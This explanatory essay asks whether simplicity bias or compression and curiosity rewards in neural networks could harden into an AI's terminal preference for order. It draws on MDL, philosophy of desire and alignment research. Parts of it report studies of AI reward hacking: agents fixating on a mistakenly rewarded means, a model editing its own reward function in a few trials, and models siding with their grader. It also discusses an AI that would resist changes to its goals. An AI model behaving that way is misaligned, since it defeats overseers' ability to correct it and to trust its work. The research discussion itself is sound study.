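# Could simplicity bias and compression objectives become an AI's terminal preferences?

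## Simplicity bias, compression and terminal preferences explained

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind most current AI, to learn simple functions when more complicated ones would fit the training data equally well. This tendency arises without anyone designing it. Researchers also deliberately give some agents compression objectives, which reward them during training for describing, predicting or exploring their surroundings better. Both raise the question of whether simplicity could become something an AI values for its own sake, which researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, call a terminal preference. A capable AI with this preference would push the world toward regular, predictable states even if that served no other goal.

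### Inductive bias

If ten points on a graph lie exactly on a straight line, the line passes through all of them, but so do infinitely many curves that swing up and down between them. The ten points alone can't determine which of these to trust for predicting an eleventh, so a learning method needs some other basis for choosing. A method's inductive bias is whatever makes it choose one solution over others that fit the training data equally well.

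Every learning algorithm needs an inductive bias, a set of assumptions that favors some solutions over others. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, calls it a basic lesson of machine learning that an algorithm can succeed in some circumstances only by making assumptions that cause it to fail in others. Simplicity bias is the inductive bias of neural networks toward functions with short descriptions or few relevant features. According to *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025), it is present "even before training". It often helps but sometimes misleads. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe the task of telling water birds from land birds in photographs. A network can do well by checking for water in the background, which is an easy feature to extract, but then misclassify a water bird photographed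 on land.

### Counting simplicity in bits

The usual measure of simplicity is the length of a description. Suppose two people agree on a code for sending 64-bit strings. The first bit of every message marks one of two formats. In the literal format, the whole string follows, so the message takes 1 + 64 = 65 bits. In the repeating format, the next six bits give the length of a block, the block follows, and the receiver copies it until all 64 places are full. The alternating string 010101… takes only 1 + 6 + 2 = 9 bits in this format. A string from 64 coin tosses almost certainly has no repeating block, so it needs 65 bits.

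The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any program can serve as the description, instead of only those allowed by a special-purpose code. Even so, few sequences of 64 coin tosses are regular enough to compress by much, whatever the language. There are 2⁶⁴ such sequences but fewer than 2⁵⁵ descriptions of 54 bits or less, so fewer than one sequence in 512 has a description that saves ten bits or more.

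Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* describes two problems with Kolmogorov complexity. No program can compute it for every string, and its value depends on the programming language. Switching between two general-purpose languages changes the length by no more than a fixed constant, which hardly matters for a string of a billion bits but can easily exceed the 56-bit gap in the example above. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that the choice of language is itself part of the inductive bias. So if an AI ever had a taste for order, people might not recognise what it liked as order.

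Practical work uses a humbler relative. Jorma Rissanen introduced the minimum description length principle (MDL) in 1978, as *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) recounts. It tells a learner to choose the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and L(D|H) the number needed to state the data D once the hypothesis is known. If the hypothesis assigns probabilities, the second term equals −log₂ P(D|H). That quantity, the negative log probability that a model gave to what it then observed, also goes by the name of surprise. (Perplexity, a common yardstick for language models, is the same thing averaged over the words or word-pieces of a text and put back on an ordinary scale; lower means more expected.) A model that predicts better therefore compresses better, and the reverse, which is why "prediction" and "compression"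 turn up almost interchangeably in this literature.

Marty and colleagues use MDL as a theory of simplicity bias. MDL counts the bits needed to state a hypothesis once, but counts the bits needed to encode its errors at every data point. Suppose a straight line takes 20 bits to state and 1 bit per point for errors, while a curve takes 100 bits to state and 0.2 bits per point for errors. The line has the shorter total below 100 points, but the curve has the shorter total above that, so the learner switches to the curve as data accumulates. On this account, simplicity bias is a penalty on complexity that enough evidence can outweigh.

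### Preferences and rewards

An instrumental preference is a preference for something only as a means to something else. A terminal preference is a preference for something for its own sake, and it persists even when that thing serves no other goal. Both can lead to the same choice. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and be thinking of her health. An assistant that wants to help her should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second, but it can't tell from this one choice which case is true.

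We can tell terminal and instrumental preferences apart by considering cases where someone gets the means without the end, or the end without the means. The blog post *theorizing about desire* (2008) describes a prisoner who wants a hacksaw in order to escape. A hacksaw that proved useless would be no consolation to him, and he would miss nothing by escaping without one. So he never wanted the hacksaw for its own sake, which is the sense of wanting that matters here.

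Philosophers also distinguish preferences from beliefs by their direction of fit. According to PhilPapers' *desire and motivation*, a belief's function is to match the world, whereas a desire's function is to get the world to match it. Simplicity bias, as defined above, applies to beliefs. It favours a model of the room with fewer terms, which is not in itself a reason to want fewer things in the room.

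Reward is a number that a training procedure assigns to an agent's behaviour and then uses to adjust the agent. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that works this way, typically aims to maximise the expected sum of γᵗrₜ over time, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor of at most 1 that can make later rewards count for less. An agent's terminal preference has to be defined separately from its reward. If the two were the same by definition, an agent trained on a reward for order would prefer order by definition, and we could not investigate whether training had produced that preference. The wiki entry *Terminal Value* on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI risk, comes close to reading the preference directly from the formula. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably destroy humanity,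 expect a much looser connection. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they predict preferences "only tangentially related to what they were trained for".

Most rewards measure success at an outside task, such as points in a game. An intrinsic reward comes from the agent's own learning or predictions. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, adds that an intrinsic reward may be computed only from what the agent observes during its lifetime, not from hidden facts about the environment. Designers usually combine the two kinds. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the total reward as rᵉ + ηₜrⁱ, where rᵉ is the task reward, rⁱ is the intrinsic bonus, and ηₜ is a scaling factor that can shrink toward zero during training.

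Early intrinsic rewards rewarded agents for surprise, on the theory that surprising places are worth exploring. But random static stays surprising forever, so an agent could keep earning the reward by watching a screen of it. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) describes later designs that reward the rate at which prediction error falls. Compression progress, the number of bits an agent saves in encoding its past observations when its model of them improves, is a reward of the same kind.

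### Three things that go by the name of simplicity

A bias toward simple functions concerns how a system represents its data. A network that fits a straight line to ten points has such a bias, but it has no preference about whether the next ten points also fall on a line, and it does nothing to make them do so.

A goal can also be simple enough to state in one sentence. The usual example is an agent that wants as many tiny titanium cubes as possible, which Yudkowsky and Soares discuss in *Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?*, another supplement to the same book. Human values seem to be among the hardest goals to state simply. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in a wiki about AI alignment, argues that one page of Python code could not hold even a standard philosopher's list of them.

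An AI could also have the goal of making the world itself simple, by bringing it into an orderly state that is regular, repetitive or predictable and so has a short description. A household robot with this goal might tidy rooms nobody uses, lining up the chairs, squaring the books on the shelves and coming back the next week to check.

The length of a goal is separate from how orderly the world would be if the goal were achieved. The cube-maker is easy to confuse with the tidier because a universe full of identical cubes would be extremely regular, but that regularity is a by-product of its goal. An agent with the equally short goal of filling as many hard drives as it can with fresh coin tosses would, if it succeeded, leave the world full of data that no program can compress. Conversely, a particular family's idea of "tidy", in which the toys may stay out but the post may not, could take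 pages to write down.

A bias toward simple functions might still make goals with short descriptions more likely, since a network has to learn its goals along with everything else. But a goal of making titanium cubes or tossing coins can be described as briefly as a goal of keeping rooms tidy, so the bias alone would not explain a preference for order.

### Two routes to a preference for order

On the unrewarded route, the system is never scored for making anything orderly. The bias of the learning process can produce the preference alone or with some help from circumstance. Suppose the household robot trained on fetching things in homes where objects on tidy shelves were quicker to find. A habit of tidying would have been useful, and a rule like "straighten whatever is crooked" is shorter than "straighten whatever is crooked if someone will later need something from it". *Curiosity Isn't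 Convergent*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, sketches a mind of roughly this sort, which cares about symmetry and about code that uses memory elegantly because an instinct of that kind once served a goal the mind has since outgrown. This is not a pure case, since training reinforced the instinct for its usefulness, but no designer asked for symmetry and the reward did not include it.

In the rewarded route, a designer deliberately gives an agent intrinsic reward for predicting or compressing what it observes. The agent learns to seek out whatever brings that reward, and keeps seeking it in places and for purposes the designer did not have in mind. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for a version of this in which an AI rewarded early on for exploring randomly might develop its own instincts and desires about gathering information. Much depends on the exact reward. A reward for low surprise favors sameness,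 and a robot could earn it by keeping every room still. If the agent is instead rewarded for compression progress, the reward stops once it has learned the pattern, so a perfectly tidy house would soon yield no more reward.

Evidence about one route is only weak evidence about the other. For example, findings about an agent rewarded directly for order during training cannot show that a network with a strong simplicity bias and no such reward would behave the same way.

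### When a bias has hardened into a preference

Even if someone found a robot tidying empty rooms, four things would have to be true before it made sense to say the robot had a terminal preference for order.

A robot that arrives late with the medicine because it stopped to straighten the books is more interesting than one that tidies without delaying its task, because it put order ahead of the task. Tidying that has no effect on the task could be idle habit, and tidying that speeds up the fetching is clearly instrumental.

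It does the same in unfamiliar settings. If the robot tidies only living rooms like those it trained in, it may have memorised a routine, but if it also starts sorting the bolts in a warehouse, it has learned something more general.

An agent with order as its goal plans ahead, so it might shut a door today to keep children from disarranging the room tomorrow. An agent acting on reflex would only straighten the chair in front of it.

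A terminal preference for order also continues once the reward that taught it is gone. Most networks stop learning when training ends, and a network that no longer changes will keep doing what it did whether or not it "wants" anything. A harder test is to continue training with the reward for order removed, whether that reward was a direct bonus or came from tidiness helping with the task, and check whether the tidying fades. A designer who shrinks an intrinsic bonus to zero partway through training has set up something close to this experiment, perhaps unintentionally.

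A small model from Marklund and colleagues shows that an agent can pursue a means at great loss without having a hardened preference for it. The agent moves around a loop of three states: a waiting state with reward 0, a means with reward −1, and an end with a large reward M, after which it returns to waiting. If the wait lasts 100 steps on average and M is 100, going round the loop earns about 0.97 per step. Suppose the training signal mistakenly credits the means with 5. Under this faulty signal, going round earns about 1.03 per step and staying at the means forever earns 5, so the best-scoring agent stays there. By the true reward it loses 1 at every step, the worst result available. But the faulty signal is still rewarding the agent for staying. If the signal is corrected and the agent is trained again, the best-scoring agent goes back to the loop, whereas a hardened preference would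 survive the correction.

Views on this possibility fall into roughly four groups. One holds that a learning bias never becomes a goal, because it selects which function a network computes and does not make the network prefer any state of the world. Another holds that useful habits can become ends, as friendship and curiosity apparently did in humans, although evolution selected for them only because they helped people leave descendants. A third holds that curiosity and compression are good values for an AI and that designers have reason to instil them deliberately. The last treats preferences as a kind of expectation, so that an agent wants a state when it predicts that state and acts to make the prediction come true. On this view, there is no sharp line between modelling a regular world and preferring one.

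## The view that a learning bias never becomes a goal

People who hold this view accept that neural networks favour simple functions but deny that the networks therefore want a simple world. The view rests on four arguments. A learning bias shapes beliefs, and beliefs differ from desires. The bias belongs to the training procedure, and the trained network need not represent it. Ordinary training gives no reward for an orderly world. And an agent can get the benefits of curiosity without valuing curiosity, so a habit doesn't become an end just because it is useful. Philosophers of mind worked out the difference between beliefs and desires, and AI alignment researchers developed most of the rest of the case. Some of those researchers, including Yudkowsky and Soares, don't go as far as claiming that a learning bias never becomes a goal.

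### Beliefs, desires and which has to give way

In 1957 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did. If the detective then writes down butter, that mistake is in the notebook, and the detective can fix it by changing the word. The list and the notebook differ in direction of fit, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* explains.

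Humeans, who follow David Hume in holding that no belief moves anyone to act without a desire, have tried to state the difference between belief and desire precisely. Michael Smith proposed a test based on what happens when someone has a perception that a claim is false. A belief in the claim tends to disappear, whereas a desire for it to be true tends to survive and to dispose the person to make it true. *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) quotes this test and argues against it.

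Suppose a network with a strong simplicity bias has seen books shelved A, B, C and predicts that D comes next, but the camera shows T. Training adjusts the network to predict better, but it doesn't move the book. A robot that wanted alphabetical shelves would move the T to where it belongs. The bias is a tendency in how the network forms predictions, so it gives way to evidence as predictions do.

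Sobel and Copp think Smith's test fails. A driver on a hot road sees what looks like a puddle but still believes the road is dry, because she doesn't trust the appearance. To repair the test, Smith would have to add that she believes what she sees, which would make his definition of belief circular. Sobel and Copp also describe a fair-weather fan whose desire for her football team to win disappears once the team starts losing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), philosophers show little sign of agreeing on what direction of fit literally amounts to. These are problems for a general definition, but a network that only predicts is not one of the hard cases.

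A robot in the forum post *Direction of Fit* is harder to classify. It shakes hands, starting from an expectation of how a handshake goes, and a single parameter sets how far it revises that expectation when it grips a real hand. If it revises freely, its handshake is passive and weak. If it hardly revises at all, it forces the other hand into the handshake it expected. So the same stored expectation can work like a belief or like a desire. But somebody had to connect the expectation to the motors, and a simplicity bias brings no such connection with it. (Active inference, a theory that builds this connection into every agent, has a different account of desire, in which Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, encode desires as prior preferences over observations.)

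Even a bias that shows up in behaviour is not necessarily a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the objection that if a desire were just a tendency to act, people who stutter would desire to stutter. The usual fix is that an agent desires something only if it tends to do whatever it believes will bring that thing about. A language model that slips into repeating a phrase has a tendency to repeat it, but would meet this stricter condition only if it also took steps to keep the repetition going.

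Direction of fit therefore shows that a bias in forming beliefs need not bring a desire with it, but not that no desire will follow. *Direction of Fit*, a philosophy preprint with the same title as the forum post, makes clear that Humeans accept that beliefs often lead directly to motivation. For example, anyone who comes to believe that the building is on fire will immediately want to leave. Humeans deny only that the link is necessary.

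### The bias stays in the training program

Weight decay, a standard technique, shows how a pressure toward simplicity can shape a network without appearing in it. A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. With weight decay, each training step changes a weight w as follows:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L(w).

Here η is the step size, λ is the strength of the decay, and ∇L(w) is the slope of the prediction error with respect to that weight. The last term moves the weight to reduce errors, while the factor (1 − ηλ) shrinks it slightly regardless of the data. If ηλ is 0.0001, a weight that never helps with prediction falls to about 37% of its starting value after 10,000 steps.

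The trained network consists of weights and rules for combining them with an input. It does not include λ, the strength of weight decay during training. When the network labels a photograph, no part of the calculation checks whether the weights are small or keeps them small. Researchers also find a simplicity bias in networks before any training, and no penalty term produces that bias.

A large language model may well have a concept of weight decay, because its training text included textbooks that describe it. It can explain the formula and discuss Occam's razor. This is knowledge about a subject, like its knowledge of volcanoes, and weight decay acted on the model's weights in the same way before the model had learned any of this.

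So a bias need not become one of the network's goals. A bias toward short descriptions could still influence which other goals the network learns.

### What ordinary training rewards

In the first phase of training, a language model guesses the next word of text that people have already written. Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, calls this postdiction in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* and compares it to guessing the answer printed at the back of a book. Because the next word is already written, the model's guesses can't make it easier to predict.

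In this setting, a preference for regularity makes a model's predictions less accurate. Suppose that after a certain phrase, texts repeat themselves half the time and continue with something new otherwise. A model that gives each possibility 50% has an average surprise of 1 bit, while a model that favors the more regular continuation and gives repetition 90% has an average surprise of about 1.74 bits. Training pushes the second model back toward 50%.

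A commenter on *Self-supervised learning and manipulative predictions* considered a model that inserts a cry for help where it should be predicting the next word, accepting a worse guess now to make later text easier to predict. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights to reduce error, discourages the cry because it lowers accuracy at that spot. Any help it gave with later predictions would not count in its favour. In the same post, Byrnes sees no incentive for a postdictive learner even to have a concept that its processing could affect anything outside the algorithm.

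This argument comes closest to showing that a preference for an orderly world will not arise, but it depends on the answers being fixed before the model guesses. Byrnes warns that if people act on a model's predictions and the results return as training data, the model can drift toward self-fulfilling prophecies. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2023) relies on a similar condition. It assumes a myopic predictor, which makes each output the best prediction it can and never chooses early outputs to make later ones easier, and it treats the chance of actually getting such a model as a separate question.

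Developers then put most language models through reinforcement learning, where outputs do have consequences. The reward is usually for a correct answer, a working program or a satisfied user. Order is not usually rewarded directly, but it can help to win the reward, as when tidy shelves help a household robot find things faster. A preference for order is not penalised merely because it goes unrewarded. Training cannot remove a preference that makes no difference to behaviour during training.

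### Doing the work of curiosity without the drive

In *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Nate Soares argues that a capable AI need not value curiosity for its own sake, even though an agent that never looked into surprises would learn little. He thinks people confuse three senses of curiosity: a pleasure that humans value in itself, a drive through which evolution produced adaptive behaviour, and a set of behaviours that help in figuring out the world. An AI that hits difficult targets will probably need the behaviours, but Soares calls the step from there to valuing curiosity for its own sake "not valid". He only suspects, however, that such an AI will not value it.

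He says the same about survival, using an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. A robot that works this out will reject any plan that involves walking in front of a truck, whether or not it has anything like a fear of death.

In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a calculation that could do curiosity's job. The value of information is the amount by which knowing something would improve the expected result of a decision. Suppose an agent can take a sure 10, or a gamble that pays 30 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0. The gamble is worth 0.3 × 30 = 9 on average, so an agent that knows nothing more takes the 10. Now let the agent find out in advance how the gamble will turn out. With probability 0.3 it learns that the gamble will pay, and takes the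 30. With probability 0.7 it learns that the gamble will fail, and takes the 10. Its expected result is

0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 10 = 16,

so finding out is worth up to 16 − 10 = 6. An agent with no interest in knowledge for its own sake will pay 5 for the answer but not 7. If the sure payment rises to 30, no answer could improve on taking it, and the agent will pay nothing.

An agent that also enjoyed finding out would overpay. If it valued the answer at 3 in itself, on top of the 6, it would be willing to pay 8 for the answer and end up with 16 − 8 = 8 on average, when it could have had a sure 10. It would also pay up to 3 for the answer when the sure payment is 30 and the answer is useless.

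The same reasoning applies to tidying. If straightening a shelf takes ten minutes and saves two minutes on every later search, five searches make up for the time spent. A robot that calculates this way will tidy the busy rooms and leave the unused ones alone.

But the value of much of what curiosity turns up seems impossible to estimate in advance. Someone who pokes at an odd patch of dirt for no reason might find buried treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a mind can learn from such cases that some information proves valuable for reasons nobody could foresee, and can set its policy accordingly. For example, it might always investigate mysterious squawking from the bathroom, but investigate discoloured soil only when that takes little effort. They also doubt that human curiosity is anywhere near optimal, since people long found an angry Thor a satisfying explanation of lightning, and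 students still find the more useful mathematical explanation dull.

They treat boredom similarly. If an agent has many levers that pay different amounts, and too little time to try them all, it does best to sample some, model how the payments vary, and then keep pulling one lever until time runs out. In an extreme case, a superintelligence that wants tasty cheesecake has a billion galaxies to make it from. It might use up one galaxy over a million years trying every plausible kind, never the same one twice, and then turn all the other galaxies into copies of the best. The result would be as regular as a universe of titanium cubes, but the regularity would again be only a by-product, because the superintelligence merely lacks a dislike of sameness.

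### A rewarded bonus need not become the goal either

Designers sometimes reward curiosity directly, but even then the agent may not come to value it. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022), who writes as TurnTrout, argued that reward does not automatically describe a trained agent's values. His essay concerns training methods that make rewarded actions more likely without learning a model of the environment to plan with. He wrote that reward "chisels cognitive grooves" into an agent, meaning that it strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action.

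Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The robot's network is probably processing trash and cans at the time, so the reward strengthens those computations. The robot may later understand that the button controls its training, but it still has no particular reason to press it, because thoughts about reward did not lead to its past rewards. Turner accepts, however, that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward maximiser, would seize control of its reward, and he expects many trained agents to care about reward to some lesser degree.

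If a bonus for compression progress replaces the button, an agent earns it by entering unfamiliar rooms. The bonus strengthens whatever computations led the agent through unopened doors. The agent may come to value new rooms, or it may keep only a habit of wandering, but it will not necessarily value compression progress.

The same argument undermines the confident version of the claim about ordinary training. If reward doesn't determine what an agent values, then leaving order out of the reward doesn't keep the agent from valuing it. In Turner's example, an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, which is also the only red object. Selecting for reward then selects just as strongly for reaching red objects, and it would select just as strongly for tidy shelves if they had always accompanied success.

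On Timothy Schroeder's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. By that definition, an agent whose learning ran on its own estimate of compression progress would desire compression progress, while a network with an unrewarded simplicity bias would not desire simplicity. The encyclopedia rates theories of this sort lowest for initial plausibility, because they allow a creature that can neither move nor feel to have desires. Schroeder's definition also doesn't predict what the agent will do once the reward for compression progress stops.

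In a later essay, Turner dropped part of his original argument. He had assumed that agents would know nothing about reward early in reinforcement learning, so training could not strengthen thoughts about it until other values had formed. But language models have already learned the concept from their training text. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually nudged its model Claude toward modifying its own reward function, and Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. Language models have also learned about elegance and order from text, so ignorance can't keep them from valuing these things.

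Newer evidence shows that training can make a model more responsive to what it thinks its training rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy read that the grader, the system that scores the model's work, preferred one coding style and that another authority, such as the user or the developer, preferred the opposite. The other copy read the reverse. The difference in how often the two copies used a given style measured how much the model sided with the grader. This difference trended upward across successive snapshots of OpenAI's o3 taken during reinforcement learning, before any safety training, while the model's preferences among the other authorities changed less.

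As Højmark and colleagues point out, the measurement does not distinguish a model that values a grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval as a means to something else. It also does not test whether a model would tamper with its reward, so it does not refute Turner's prediction. If a model that seeks approval believed that its grader liked tidy work, it would produce tidy work for as long as it believed this, but the tidiness would still be a means to approval.

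### Whether a curiosity drive would arise anyway, and whether it would last

One commenter on *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* expects powerful AIs to have curiosity drives unless developers make a considerable effort to avoid them. A superintelligence could calculate the value of information and plan to explore when that is useful. A system that is still learning can't yet do this, so it needs another source of curious behaviour. A curiosity drive supplements its reward and lets it improve its models and abilities through free play.

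Another commenter on the post argues that play may be unnecessary. A kitten has to learn to pounce because nobody can copy a grown cat's skills into its brain, but a robot cat could start with fully trained weights, and a fleet of robot cats could pool their experience. Curiosity likewise helps only under certain conditions, such as when an agent's surroundings have something left to learn and the agent lives long enough to benefit from learning it. Developers can also give an AI huge records of what humans have already tried, or run many copies that each commit to a different hypothesis, so a single agent might not need curiosity.

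The two commenters disagree about training conditions, which vary from system to system. If a drive speeds learning and developers have no easier substitute, the claim that it "need not" appear gives little assurance that it won't.

If a reflective mind does acquire a drive, Yudkowsky and Soares think it might well replace the drive with a calculation. Drives waste effort, for instance on useless puzzle games, and an agent with finite resources gets more of what it wants by wasting less. They also don't expect a mind without the drive to install one. That would be like a person taking a pill to make opening car doors delightful, or a chess grandmaster trying to become sentimental about pawns.

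The argument for replacement works only if the agent values its curiosity as a means to something else. In Yudkowsky and Soares's own example, an AI that wants only titanium cubes would refuse to make itself seek happiness instead, because it judges the change by its present goal and foresees fewer cubes. By the same logic, an AI that valued discovery for its own sake might adopt better methods of inquiry, but it would use them to discover more and would go on valuing discovery. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to make their pursuit of information more efficient provided they don't prefer doing it "in an emotional way". An AI that reflected on its habits would therefore tend to keep the ones that had already become ends and drop the rest.

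Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would most likely choose instrumental strategies by pure calculation, though they don't call this guaranteed. They allow that language models may "get some instrumental strategies mixed into their terminal values just like humans did". One example would be the AI they imagine that still wants code to use memory elegantly, long after it has outgrown the goal this instinct once served. They are more confident that AIs won't care about human-style curiosity, because it is only one of many ways to serve the same function. This reasoning doesn't justify equal confidence that AIs will lack a taste for order, since such a taste need not resemble anything human.

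## The view that useful habits can become ends, and the human precedent

Some people who study the goals of AI systems think an AI could come to want order for its own sake because keeping things orderly was once useful to it. They can accept that a simplicity bias is not a desire, because they think the desire forms later, when training strengthens a habit that helps with some task and the habit persists after it stops being useful. They cite a human precedent: people enjoy symmetry, clear pictures and neat explanations even when these have no practical use.

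### How a means could turn into an end

Order makes planning easier. Suppose a household robot looks after 64 objects in 64 places. If every object has a fixed place, the robot finds any of them at the first look. If someone has shuffled them, it needs 32.5 looks on average. Shuffling affects planning even more, because a plan for fetching three objects has to allow for 64 × 63 × 62 = 249,984 possible arrangements instead of one. So a robot that straightens shelves as it passes will tend to fetch things sooner than one that doesn't.

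Reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever came before success. When the robot delivers the medicine, training strengthens the computations it used to find the medicine and, more weakly, those it used to straighten the shelf earlier in the day. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps after the straightening still counts for about 37% of its full value.

Many training methods tighten this link. They have the agent learn an estimate V of how much reward will follow from each state, and they strengthen or weaken an action according to

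δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward for the step, γ is the discount factor, s is the state before the action and s′ is the state after it. Suppose V is 6 for an untidy room and 10 for a tidy one, and take γ as 1 for simplicity. Straightening the room earns no reward, but δ = 0 + 10 − 6 = 4, so training strengthens the straightening on the spot, before anyone has asked for anything. Inside the agent, a tidy room now does some of the work of a reward.

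This is not yet a terminal preference. If people stop asking for things and training continues, the estimate for a tidy room falls to that for an untidy one, δ drops to zero, and the habit is no longer reinforced. The preference becomes terminal only if something in the network favours order whether or not order predicts success.

Training could produce a robot that values order for its own sake if tidying always helped it succeed. One robot might want only to fetch things, and tidy because it expects this to help. Another might also want tidy rooms for their own sake. If tidying helped in every training home, the two would behave identically and earn identical rewards, so training would not favour the first. A robot could learn that order was just a means only in a home where tidying didn't help. After training, in a house where nobody ever asks for anything, only the second robot would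 have a reason to tidy.

"Never" is a strict condition. If one training home in twenty has a storeroom that nobody enters, the second robot wastes time tidying it, and training pushes the robot toward tidying only where that helps. This push is weak if the storeroom takes only a few seconds to tidy, so the mechanism is most plausible for kinds of order that nearly always help and take little effort to maintain. Training also doesn't determine how strong such a preference is. If order never competed with the task during training, nothing determined which the robot would put first.

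Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, lists goals of this kind among six possibilities for an imagined AI that can do a research engineer's work. He calls them proxies, goals that correlated with reward in training but don't maximise it in new settings. His examples are knowledge, power and resources, which are useful for almost anything, but he doesn't mention order. He also raises the objection that the goals developers intended would earn high reward too, so it's unclear why the AI wouldn't learn one of those instead. For example, "fetch what people ask for" predicts the robot's reward better than "keep rooms tidy".

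The robot might learn both goals. Kokotajlo describes compromises in which an AI weighs several goals against each other, or pursues one goal under some condition and another goal otherwise. For example, a robot might fetch when someone asks and tidy when nobody does. It could then have a preference for order without losing the intended goal. Kokotajlo says he is extremely uncertain about all six possibilities.

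The example closest to a taste for order is the mind that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine in their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which cares about memory-efficient code and about symmetry, though not in a particularly human sense. These are two of some 200 things it wants, which it combines into a single score, choosing whatever action has the highest expected score. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the origin of only the preference for efficient code, saying that gradient descent "burned that instinct into its mind" because it was once useful. We could imagine that the AI trained on computers with little memory, where wasteful programs crashed, and that it still rewrites working programs to save memory even though it now has plenty.

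Like the AI that wouldn't trade titanium cubes for happiness, this AI would keep its taste, because dropping that taste would lower its present score. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example to illustrate how different a mind could be from a human's. They don't predict that the first superintelligence will work this way, and they cite no experiment in which a network acquired such a taste.

### When a reward confuses means with ends

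Marklund and colleagues devised a loop of three states (a waiting state, a means and an end) in which slightly confusing the means with the end can do a lot of damage. Reaching the end earned a reward of 100, and the wait averaged 100 steps. When the means was mistakenly given a reward of 5, the agent that scored best under that mistaken reward stayed at the means forever.

A much smaller mistake would have been enough. If ε is the chance of leaving the waiting state at each step, here 0.01, a formula in Marklund and colleagues' appendix implies that staying at the means scores best once its credit exceeds

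εM / (1 + ε) = 1 / 1.01 ≈ 0.99.

So a credit of 1 will do, which is a hundredth of the reward for the end.

Marklund and colleagues define the confusion in terms of value, the reward that a state leads to later under the best behaviour, measured relative to the average. The means is worth −1 in reward, but its value is about 97 points above that of the waiting state, because the end comes next. A faulty signal r̂ conflates reward and value if, after rescaling it and shifting it by a constant, it equals

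(1 − β)r + βV,

where r is the true reward, V is the value, and β is the degree of conflation. At β = 0 the signal would be correct, and at β = 1 it consists entirely of value. With the numbers above, a β of about 2% is enough to keep the agent at the means. The main theorem generalises this. However small β is, if M is large enough and ε small enough, the best-scoring agent stays at the means.

An environment is this sensitive when some states offer high reward but the agent can't visit them often, and other states have high value and are easy to visit often but give well below average reward. A household robot's environment could meet both conditions. The robot can complete a fetch only when someone wants something, but it can straighten shelves all day. If its reward included a small credit for tidy shelves, it might do best by tidying and never answering a request.

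Human feedback can introduce this error into a reward function. Developers often learn the function from people's choices between samples of behaviour, and people choose partly by what they expect to happen next. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps in this way, and the learning method treats their choices as judgments of immediate reward, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant, so it completely conflates reward with value. They cite agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward. An agent has to cross a ladder to reach a key, but the learned reward gave credit for reaching the top rung, and the agent stayed there indefinitely.

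The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real settings. More importantly here, their result concerns reward functions, not goals that a network forms unprompted. The paper does not show that a network with a correct reward would start treating a means as an end. But the arithmetic suggests that even a slight terminal preference for order could dominate an agent's behaviour if order were always available and success at the task were rare.

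### Whether people like what is easy to process

According to one psychological theory, humans have something like a taste for simplicity. In *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure* (2004), Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman proposed that the more easily people process an object, the more they like it. They use "aesthetic pleasure" to mean pleasure in an object that involves no reasoning about its usefulness, which makes it a fair candidate for a terminal preference.

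In one experiment they review, people saw slightly degraded pictures of everyday things such as a desk or a bird. Just before each picture, an outline appeared too briefly for anyone to notice. When the outline matched the picture, people recognised the picture faster and liked it more. They didn't know about the outlines, so they can't have been adjusting their answers to suit the experimenters.

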